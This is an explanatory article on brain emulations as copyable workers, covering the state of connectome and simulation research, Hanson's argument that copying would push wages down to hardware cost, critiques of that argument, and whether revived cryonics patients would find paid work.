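# Emulated minds as workers: their economic value and whether their lives would be worth living

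## What is an emulated mind, and how could a dead person become one?

A brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. Economists and philosophers are interested in the idea because an emulation would be a worker that someone could copy like any other file. Cheap copying might push wages down to the cost of running the hardware, which raises the questions of whether these workers would be free and whether they would be glad to exist. Some of them might be people who died before the technology arrived and had arranged for someone to preserve their brains.

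### From a brain to a running program

The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) sets out the basic idea. Suppose neuroscientists find small units in the brain (synapses, single cells or clusters of cells) that have a limited number of internal states and ways of affecting their neighbours. Suppose they also have a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes in response to its inputs. They could then take apart a real brain, record each unit's state and connections, and simulate all the units together on a computer. The simulation should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, though it won't match it in every detail. Hanson thinks such unit models must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states are stable against small disturbances, but he grants that the models may be hard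 to find.

Hanson compares this with porting software, which means moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can translate it and get a working version without knowing why it works. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of neurons and synapses. Engineers wouldn't need to understand how billions of those parts produce a sense of humour or a talent for contract law. But without that understanding they couldn't easily change those traits, so early emulations would have roughly the motives, moods and abilities of the people they came from.

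*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for emulating an animal's brain in the laboratory. Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in the living animal. After it dies, they preserve the brain's structure with chemicals and cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the nervous system. Modellers turn the diagram into a program, adjust its settings until the model neurons behave like the recorded ones, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

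Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the right outputs by any means, while an emulation gives them by reproducing the original's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. They illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the actual memory or report that it had none.

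The last step, giving the emulation a body, is necessary. Hanson expects that an emulation with no connection to the world would go crazy or attempt suicide. He expects the same of most early models that weren't quite good enough, such as ones that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. Very crude eyes and fingers might be enough at first for work like mathematics or novel-writing.

### What changes when the worker is software

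Once a machine can read out the complete state of an emulated brain and write it into another, a saved state can serve as a backup. If an accident destroys the hardware, the person resumes from the last save, with no memory of anything since. The same file can be sent by cable. Someone can stop the program and restart it an hour or a century later, and the person would notice only that the world had changed. If the saved state is loaded into a second machine while the first keeps running, there are two people with the same memories up to that moment, who then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson regards copying as the most dramatic of these departures from ordinary life because a copy needs no childhood or training, so copies of one good contract lawyer could make up a large part of the profession.

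An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. In one example, Hanson assumes that a brain model needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second to run at human speed, and that engineers can build computers out of molecular machinery. An emulation could then run about 260 times faster than a human brain, in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall that draws 16 watts. It would experience a year in about a day and a half of calendar time. The machinery is hypothetical, but faster thought would need faster hardware of any kind, and for many jobs the extra speed may not be worth the expense.

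Whoever controls the hardware can also erase the file. This allows new working arrangements, such as creating a copy for an afternoon's task, keeping the finished work and deleting the copy that evening. Hanson guesses that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, emulations could go crazy in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn, in which case employers would want backups from before the decline.

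### Volunteers, copies and the revived dead

A living volunteer chooses to be scanned. Hanson expects that some people would agree even if the scan destroyed their brains, and that investors would pay for the scans because the resulting workers should be productive. The volunteer knows roughly what the world is like on the day of the scan, has skills that somebody wants, and can ask about the terms.

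A copy comes from an existing emulation and needs no new scan, so the expense is mostly the hardware. It begins with all the original's memories, including the memory of agreeing to be copied, but nobody could have asked the copy itself for consent beforehand. If it had never been made, nobody would have lost anything they had.

A revived person died, perhaps many decades earlier, and was preserved because they or their relatives had arranged it. Their skills and any consent they gave date from before death, when they could only guess at the world they would be revived in. But revival, if it works, gives them back a life that had already started. Once they run as software, others can copy them too, so a person revived as a patient can become the source of a thousand copies who work.

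Biostasis is the preservation of people in the hope of later recovery, and cryonics is its best-known form. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods as deep cooling with protective chemicals, fixation with aldehydes, or both. Aldehydes bind molecules together in a way that no current technology can undo selectively, so fixed tissue can't be revived by any known means. But emulation requires tissue whose structure can be read, not living tissue, and laboratories already fix brains before they slice and scan them. Delay is a worse problem, because the brain's structure decays once blood stops flowing. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how long after cardiac arrest there would be an even chance that 95% of synapses had become untraceable, assuming that cooling starts within minutes. Most answers fell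 between a few hours and five days.

A dead brain also lacks a recording of its activity in life, which the laboratory sequence relies on. Researchers would have to infer how a revived person's neurons behaved entirely from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

### How far the technology has come

The largest nervous system anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. The map, which an international consortium published in September 2026, contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, even with AI helping to assemble the images, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The scientists want to map small fish next, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A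 human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly's.

Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It yielded 1.4 petabytes of data and some 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked 104 at release. At the same resolution as the mouse estimates, data from a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and scanning the brain within ten years at current speeds would require about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

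Those figures may soon be out of date. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay by one of the contributors to the 2025 report, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay puts the job at about five years and $100 million. The savings would come from swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve it, colouring neurons with protein barcodes, and using AI to check the tracing. This is a projection by someone who wants the project to happen. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, but all three methods exist.

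Simulations look much further along than brain maps if one counts only neurons. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. According to Asimov Press, this was not an emulated person, because the team extrapolated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. Because the model didn't reproduce any person's actual connections, it held no one's memories. In 2025 American and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Their model draws on much richer biological data, but it still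 relies on databases of cell types and connections rather than one mouse's complete wiring.

Only very small animals have both a full wiring map and a working model built on it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on its wiring, with a simulated body attached, reproduce some of its basic behaviour. The fruit fly is the largest animal to have both. A model from 2024 used the traced wiring of a fly to predict which neurons respond to sugar and start feeding. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had joined such a model to a simulated body, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the resulting video, in which the insect rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The announcement is hard to assess because, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full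 brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted, the published code covered the older brain model and the company had not released the part that links it to the body. When the male fly map came out, hobbyists connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source code do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the one in the title was overtrained on a single music track and made little use of what the fly "saw".

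Several things needed to emulate a human are still missing: the wiring diagram, the hormones and non-neuronal cells that modulate the wiring, an accurate account of how each neuron fires, and plasticity, the changes in connections through which a brain learns. Asimov Press lists these as the minimum and adds that no existing model of any animal has them all. Plasticity matters especially for work, because a worker without it could not remember yesterday's instructions. Electron microscopes show little of the relevant chemistry, and Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out. They also expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. The Asimov Press essay nonetheless judges a human emulation likely within the next few decades.

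### What people who preserve brains expect

McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work or have worked in biostasis to answer a questionnaire in the spring of 2025, and 22 did. Most were researchers, many also took part in preserving patients, and 13 had ten or more years in the field. They had to assume that technology had advanced as far as necessary and that the preserved patients were still in storage. Under those assumptions, they gave emulation an average 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. The average was 53% for repair by molecular machines and 23% for a less ambitious kind of cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be the first method available. The median respondent gave even odds that a whole laboratory animal could be reversibly frozen by 2050, and a human in the second half of the century.

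The 62% is a mean, not a median. It estimates the chance that the method could work for at least one preserved person, and it sets aside the risk that the storage company goes bankrupt or civilisation collapses first, so a particular customer's chances must be lower. The respondents had chosen this line of work, and some of the paper's authors run or own preservation companies, which the paper discloses. Even so, four of 21 respondents said that no indirect measure of brain quality would convince them that a person's memories had survived.

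The 22 respondents also disagreed about whether an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival, with continuity of experience. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure.

### Two assumptions

What follows assumes that an emulation can be conscious and can be the same person as the one who died, though people dispute both. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate was 88% that brain simulations could in principle have experiences. The respondents gave a median probability of only 15% that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously. The closest philosophical puzzle about identity is the teletransporter, which scans a traveller, destroys the body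 and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a survey of philosophers that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% called this death and 35% called it survival. The puzzle is harder when there are several copies. Some advocates of emulation hold that each copy becomes a distinct person at once, so deleting it kills someone. Others think that a person consists mainly in memories, and that deletion can be harmless if the memories persist elsewhere. Emulations without experience may still do useful work, but they would have no welfare to consider. If emulations have experience but are not the people they remember being, all the welfare questions remain, but emulation would not have brought anyone back.

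If both assumptions hold, an emulated mind can be valuable in two separate senses. Its value to whoever pays for it is the income from its work minus the cost of running it. Its life is worth living for the emulated person if they would, informed and on reflection, rather have that life than not. Either kind of value can exist without the other, since a copy that earns its owner a fortune could wish it had never existed, and a revived person who is delighted to be alive could have no work to sell.

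## Why would the wages of emulated workers fall to the cost of running them?

If an emulation earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of that kind of work and lowers its price. Copying stays profitable until a copy earns just enough to pay for its hardware. Hanson has made versions of this argument since 1994. It depends on emulations being the cheapest way to get skilled work done, which would be false if AI could do the same work on less hardware.

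### The lawyer who agrees to copies

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* describes a contract lawyer who runs as an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, so the copy would have to start without them. Hanson thinks she could plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy can practise contract law, that depends largely on whether its wages, plus the interest on any savings it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

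If lawyers earn enough, the copy doesn't need savings. It can borrow to pay for its brain and body, repay the loan out of its salary, and still have enough left to be glad it exists. The original lawyer may like having copies for company but won't like competing with them for clients. Given all this, she will agree to a copy only if the expected income is above some level.

Her copies think as she does, so they also agree to be copied as long as the going wage is above the threshold, and copying stops when the wage falls to it. Hanson grants that some emulations, perhaps most, would not reason this way, but this makes little difference because only those who agree multiply. His argument needs only a few willing lawyers, enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up. The wage for contract law then drops to near the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their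 work even though there are more lawyers than before.

Wages are only partly protected in trades where no emulation has experience. If a trade pays more than an emulation's minimum, even after the cost of learning it, lenders will finance copies to learn it. Hanson expects delays, though, because people learn most of a job from their co-workers, who at first would mostly be human. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so janitors should be safe for longer than programmers.

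Bill Woolsey, commenting on a 2016 Econlib post in which the economist Bryan Caplan criticised Hanson's ideas, asked what all these emulations would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes the things its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Under a later Econlib post, Woolsey argued that in Malthus's theory workers multiply as a side effect of people wanting sex. Emulations have no such drive, so he asked why anyone would fill the world with them. The lawyer's case suggests that this could happen without anyone wanting more lawyers for their own sake, since the lender wants interest, the client wants cheap contracts, and the original only has to be willing.

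### Where the fall in wages stops

Hanson describes two points at which wages could stop falling. They reach the limit of values when almost no capable emulation thinks further copies are worth making at the going wage, though workers might still live quite well on it. They reach the limit of subsistence when emulations can't live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their productivity, and so their pay, by more than it saved.

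Hanson thinks that if people's values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling before they reached subsistence, because few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for that little. But he expects copying to change which values are common. Each time wages dropped, only emulations who value life even when it is hard would still agree to be copied, and they would pass on that attitude far more reliably than parents pass theirs to children. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Eventually the typical worker would descend from a handful of unusual people, and wages would approach subsistence.

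Hanson argues that, in the long run, selection favours whichever line of copies earns the best return on all its spending, including spending on leisure, so falling wages need not leave emulations as poor as possible. An emulation who skips rest that would have earned back its cost falls behind competitors, as does one who makes copies for fun and runs out of money. Spending that does nothing for long-term productivity disappears.

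A survey showing that most people would refuse to live like this would not refute Hanson, because copies of a few capable people who accept can supply the whole market. People's values would keep wages up only if everyone who is good at the job refused, or if somebody could stop those who didn't.

### What goes into the wage

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the wage for any type of job into three parts: the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one emulated brain, the cost of training an emulation for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Without that payoff, nobody would train a rival to the first emulation in the trade, and that emulation could charge what it liked. The total is the price of the work, whether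 the money goes to the worker or to an owner.

The invented figures below assume that training someone for either job costs $5 million and that each copy then works for ten years. The training cost is split among 10,000 copies in the common job and 100 in the rare job.

| Yearly cost per worker | Common job | Rare job | Common job, hardware at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and running | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
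| Share of training | $50 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Payoff for a second competitor | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Wage | $1,100 | $6,050 | $600 |

The worker in the rare job earns over five times as much, but the difference repays whoever financed the training. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted at Econlib, Hanson explains that the wage premium for being clever or healthy mostly vanishes, because copying can make the most gifted worker as plentiful as any other. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

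In the last column, the price of hardware has halved and the wage has fallen by 45%, from $1,100 to $600. The worker still has $50 left after paying for hardware and training, because its hardware bill has fallen from $1,000 to $500 and it still pays $50 towards the training. A wage in dollars is therefore a poor guide to how an emulation lives. Hanson adds that spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoys them.

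The phrase "near subsistence" doesn't specify how much workers have left over, which matters a good deal to them. Peter McCluskey, in a review of *The Age of Em*, asked whether Hanson meant 1% above subsistence or 50%. If a worker spends the whole surplus on running without working, 50% buys half an hour of free time for every hour of work and necessary rest, and 1% buys 36 seconds. Hanson replied under the review that he should have been clearer and guessed that 10% is typical, which would buy six minutes. McCluskey also suggested that one could just as well describe these workers as rich people with high living expenses, and doubted that any objective measure could settle which description is right.

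Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a looser bound. By the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to tweak a mind, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Both figures can be right, because subsistence also includes hardware for the hours an emulation isn't working. An emulation who works eight hours in twenty-four needs three hours of hardware for each hour of work before it has any surplus. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only one, so it can work for a lower wage.

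### Why machines could raise wages first and lower them later

The lawyer's case covers one profession. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* Hanson built a model of a whole economy, and he wanted it to fit an awkward fact, which is that machines have so far mostly raised wages. The model starts from a standard production function:

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>

Y is total output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Because the inputs are multiplied together, more computers make an hour of labour more valuable. Hanson then splits labour into L = H + U, where H is the work of humans and U the work of machines intelligent enough to replace them, such as emulations. H and U are added rather than multiplied, so a machine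 worker takes the place of a human one.

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this model is αY/L. Renting a computer for a year costs its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling, since the rent has to cover the machine's loss of value. If prices halve every two years and interest is 5% (an invented figure), the rent is about 40% of the purchase price.

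While computers are expensive, the rent on a machine that could replace a worker is higher than the worker's wage, so nobody builds such machines. U is zero, and the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. The wage rises as the economy grows, and ordinary computers help the economy grow. Eventually the falling rent meets the rising wage. From then on, investors build machine workers whenever the wage is above the rent, and the extra labour pushes the wage back down. The wage therefore falls with the rent as computers get cheaper.

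Hanson put deliberately cautious numbers into the model: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, human population growth of 1.5% a year, general technical progress of 1% a year, and computer prices that halve every two years. Without machine workers, output grows at 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years, much as it does in the real economy. With them, it grows at 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. Most of the difference arises because factories can produce machine workers on demand, while human labour grows only as fast as the population. If output doubles every 18 months while pay per worker halves every 24, the number of workers must double about every ten months.

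The switch is abrupt in this version because every job becomes open to machines at the same time. Hanson also tried a version in which humans are much better than computers at some jobs and only slightly better at others. Computers take the easiest jobs first, and human wages keep rising as long as enough jobs are left and the economy grows faster than the human population. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless the human advantage in the last jobs is unlimited. The change could still be quick. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years.

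Owners of capital do very well out of this. Someone who holds a constant fraction of the economy's capital has an income that doubles every 18 months, even if their own labour is worth almost nothing. In his 1994 essay, Hanson advised readers to diversify into shares and property for this reason. He argued that most people would gain on balance if they owned a bit of everything, including firms that lend to emulations, and if emulations spent a large enough part of their wages on repaying those loans. Humans without assets, who have only their labour to sell, may or may not get charity, Hanson says.

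The growth rates are very sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Hanson lets technology improve with production experience instead of at a fixed pace, reducing the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. He presents this as a sign that his main estimates are conservative, but it is also a reason not to rely on any one of them. The direction of wages depends much less on these assumptions, since it follows from machine workers replacing people one for one and getting cheaper.

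### An economy that doubles every month

*The Age of Em* estimates that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks, much faster than once every 18 months. Hanson adopts one month as a working figure, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he explained why he doesn't find this absurd. Factories can already make machines very fast, but a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500, so slow growth in the number of workers limits economic growth. That limit would disappear if factories could make workers too.

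The number comes from two arguments, which Caplan quotes in his critique at Econlib. One starts from 3D printers that can make about half their own components in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. The other is an extrapolation from history. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double in between a week and a month.

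Caplan calls the forecast the book's "single craziest claim". He allows that the printer argument has superficial appeal but thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way. Zoning rules alone might be enough to slow growth, and even the friendliest governments have many other regulations. Natural resources and good locations are limited. If emulations were bad at any one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

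In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects somebody to overcome these too, because a city or nation that did so might quickly dominate the world. *Caplan Debate Status*, his summary of the dispute, adds that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. Caplan replied at Econlib that monthly doubling means getting past "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling is generous even if emulations arrive. He finally concluded, also at Econlib, that the world economy will never double even in a year.

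One in a million looks far too confident for a world with no precedent, but Caplan is right that the evidence for a doubling time of one month is thin. Two earlier jumps are a very small sample, and a printer that makes half its own parts is a long way from an industry that can reproduce chip factories, power stations and everything that supplies them. But little of this affects the conclusion about wages. In Hanson's own model, wages fall in an economy that doubles every 18 months, and the lawyer's wage falls at any growth rate, provided factories can build hardware faster than the demand for lawyers grows.

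### Ways to keep wages up

Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a response to Hanson's claim that living standards will probably return to subsistence in the long run, lists six ways in which humanity might avoid this:

- A world government or superpower controls the population.
- Strong defences let nations or smaller groups limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out.
- A nation's power comes to depend on having a lot of machinery per person, so nations that don't limit births fall behind.
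- Economic growth turns out to have no limit.
- Ideas that spread by absorbing people's time and money leave them with less for children.
- Disease, war, natural disasters or something stranger keeps cutting the population back.

Hanson replied in the comments that he was giving best estimates, mostly about median income, not claiming near certainty. He said strong defences might keep some nations rich without raising the world median, and that today's physics is good enough to estimate how much economic value an atom could hold, even if nobody can prove a limit. He added that the argument about ideas would count against any use of resources that doesn't spread ideas, and that having children may be a good way to spread them. On machinery he only told Wei Dai to learn more growth theory, which isn't much of an answer. Wei Dai objected to the choice of the median because people care about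 average income, which can be high while most people are poor. Hanson said that theory makes clearer predictions about medians.

The list is about humanity in general, and cheap copying weakens some of its items. Endless growth would raise wages only if it outpaced copying, and copies can multiply as fast as factories build hardware. A war or disaster could reduce the population, but the survivors could restore it from backups. Copying weakens population control less, because the argument that wages would fall depends on copying being allowed.

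Hanson considered bans on copying in 1994 and thought they would mostly cause delay. Without a world government or a strong international agreement, some country would go ahead, and even a world government might miss copies that people hid with cryptography. He thought delay had drawbacks too, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime, making the eventual change more sudden and giving the first few people copied a bigger lead over everyone else. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax emulations and copies and give the proceeds to the people who lose out. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

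Hanson conceded a little more in *The Age of Em* (2016), accepting that strong global coordination could keep copying in check, but he said this would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He may be overstating the difficulty. A file is easy to hide, but a large workforce of copies would need computers, power and cooling, which inspectors can look for. The harder problem, which he raised first, is that a single country that opts out could fill the market.

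Hanson makes a similar case against minimum wages. In the io9 interview he agreed that a legal minimum could raise pay, but said it would disadvantage the places that adopted it in a very competitive world. He argued that the further the minimum was above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by running hidden copies of themselves, and that preventing this might take draconian enforcement. He says he assumes light regulation partly because it is easier to analyse. He expects many jurisdictions to regulate eventually and the less competitive ones to lose ground.

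Emulations might also keep wages up by agreeing not to undercut each other. All copies of one person share an interest in this, and Hanson expects that some families of copies would want to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member could make more on its own. A family that has spent millions on training has to charge more than its running cost to get the money back, as software companies do now. This is the source of the third part of the wage formula. One family can hold its price until a second family with the same skill finds it worthwhile to enter the trade. After that, both families, and anyone else who could learn the job, would have to avoid undercutting each other. In the passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, the forecast of near-subsistence wages explicitly assumes that enough emulations are willing to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

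### Is a wage equal to running cost a low wage?

Economists have recently studied what happens to human wages once AI can do every job. Their models don't include emulations, but the mathematics is nearly the same, because an emulation is also a machine that can replace a worker.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a result much like Hanson's. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, the wage for any skill can't stay above the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and the share of income that goes to human labour shrinks towards zero. But Restrepo also shows that total human wages end up no lower than before. If a small fraction of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old way of producing, their output would be worth as much as they used to earn. The move can't raise total output, because a competitive economy already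 arranges production as well as it can. The workers must therefore have been worth at least that much outside the zone. Their wages equal the rent on the computers that could replace them, and that rent is high because computing power is so useful.

The argument requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, the workers in the zone have to compete with the rest of the economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails, though he thinks AI would also expand the supply of such inputs.

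The economist Philip Trammell shows that the effect on wages depends on how well machines substitute for people and on returns to scale. If doubling all labour and capital doubles output, and machines are perfect substitutes for people, output has the form Y = AK + BL, where K is capital and L is labour. The wage is then B, however many machines there are. If machines still complement human work a little, the wage rises as machines are added. It falls reliably when substitution is nearly perfect and returns to scale are decreasing, as in Y = √(AK + BL), because adding machines leaves each worker fewer natural resources to work with. Trammell doubts that this effect is strong now, since natural resources account for only a small share of today's output.

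Wages can also fall if capital becomes very productive without any workers. Investors will then move it out of the tools that people use, and human wages can drop towards zero even with constant returns. Cheaper machine workers can lower wages too. In one of Trammell's examples, the wage is proportional to the capital needed to build one human-equivalent robot, raised to the power α, where α is the exponent on ordinary equipment. With α at one third, a thousandfold fall in the capital needed per robot would cut the wage to a tenth. Hanson's growth model has both decreasing returns (his exponents add up to 0.77) and machine workers that keep getting cheaper relative to other capital, which helps explain why wages fall in it.

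In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that decreasing returns will eventually outweigh technological progress. New technology can make up for the scarcity of land and energy for a long time, perhaps with rising wages, but it can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He also rejects the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, because this implies only that they gain from trade, and they could do so and still not earn enough to eat.

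*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a case in which AI learns to do tasks from the data that workers generate by doing them. When tasks are complementary, the economy shifts towards the tasks that people still do, and AI learns those too, so wages stagnate in the long run. Wages grow without limit only if tasks can substitute for one another easily enough. An emulation of a worker would not need this data because it would already know the job.

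Some customers might insist on human service. When Hanson assumes that human-only work keeps 5% of output, human wages rise with the economy even after machines take over all other work, and output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives reasons to doubt that such tastes would keep labour's share of income high. One is that time spent on human services leaves less time for other goods, which may be far better. Even if labour's share falls, human wages can still be good if the economy grows much larger. But emulations are unlikely to benefit from a preference for real humans.

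The more hopeful results don't carry over to emulations either, because emulations have to pay for the hardware that runs their minds and humans don't. Suppose enough computing power to run one mind costs $200,000 a year. A human earning that much lives well, but an emulation earning the same owes all of it for hardware. Returns to scale and the usefulness of computers determine how high this rent is, but what the emulation has left after paying it depends on how freely others can make copies that compete with it. Emulations do have one protection, since nobody would keep running workers at a loss for long, whereas human wages can fall below what a human needs to live. An emulation that owned its hardware, or enough shares in the companies that rent it out, would collect the $200,000 as well as pay it.

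## Would anyone pay for the labour of a revived person?

Probably nobody would pay for a revived person's labour, except perhaps in the first years of the technology. Employers who can copy any worker will mostly copy the best ones they can find, and somebody who died decades ago is unlikely to be among them. AI may also do the same work for less than it costs to run a human mind. But people could have other reasons to revive the dead, and the reason would greatly affect the revived person's life.

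### Whom the market would copy

Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people, the ones who turn out to be most productive in the new economy. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he was already too old to be one of them. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, puts the upper end of his range at about a thousand people, each with perhaps billions of copies. Hanson expects employers to use copies mostly at a subjective age (the number of years a mind has experienced) of around 50, when he thinks productivity peaks.

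In Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, the first people scanned are volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers, followed soon by the most promising young children. The scans destroy the brain, and Hanson doesn't discuss who would consent for the children. In 1994 he had thought that early technology probably couldn't scan a child's brain and then model its development correctly, so scanning children would have to wait.

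The cost of scanning is one reason to expect so few originals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) charts the cost of mapping a brain's wiring, falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. Even at $1, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion. No single worker could repay that, but 86 million copies could repay it at $1,000 each. An investor with that much at stake would choose the original carefully.

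In two footnotes to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that many of the first emulations might instead be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains and experiment on them, and that patients might want to grant this permission explicitly. Patients are already legally dead, so a destructive scan would not legally kill them. Hanson also argued that early emulations could have a large advantage over later ones, because they would have more experience and employers would already know what they could do. If scanning were expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. A patient scanned early enough could then be among the most copied people.

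Both forecasts could be right, since the footnotes are about who is available while the technology is experimental, and the later writings are about whom investors would pick once it works. Being available early wouldn't help a patient much without skills that somebody wanted. Most people die well after 50, with no backup from their best years. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so a revived 80-year-old would have more trouble learning new skills to replace outdated ones. Someone who died in an accident at 30 would be a better investment. Engineers might learn to reverse the ageing of an emulated brain, but that would take some of the understanding of brains that emulation isn't supposed to need.

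### Workers who don't mind

Hanson's typical worker is unusual in character as well as ability, because falling wages select for people who value life even when it is hard. Hanson also expects selection to favour people who are relaxed about death. He imagines a copy that might earn a great deal but will most likely run out of money and be evicted from its brain and body. Many people would refuse to make such a copy because they would see the eviction as a death. Others would compare it to being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. This second group can take more of these profitable gambles, so their copies should eventually outnumber everyone else's.

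Reason's reviewer doubted that copies would accept being ended calmly. Each would be a fully aware mind with its own identity, which the reviewer saw as a huge potential source of conflict. But the reviewer conceded that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to organise a revolt.

Hanson mentions a nastier way to get willing workers. Someone could alter a mind's values with torture or the equivalent of drugs, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that nobody would need it, because human values already vary a lot and members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another.

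A person in storage does not go through this selection. Selection changes which minds are common, but it doesn't change how any particular person feels about poverty or being copied. If Hanson is right that the typical emulated worker would be glad to exist on a low wage, that is largely because few copies were made of people who wouldn't be. A revived person could hate the same job at the same pay.

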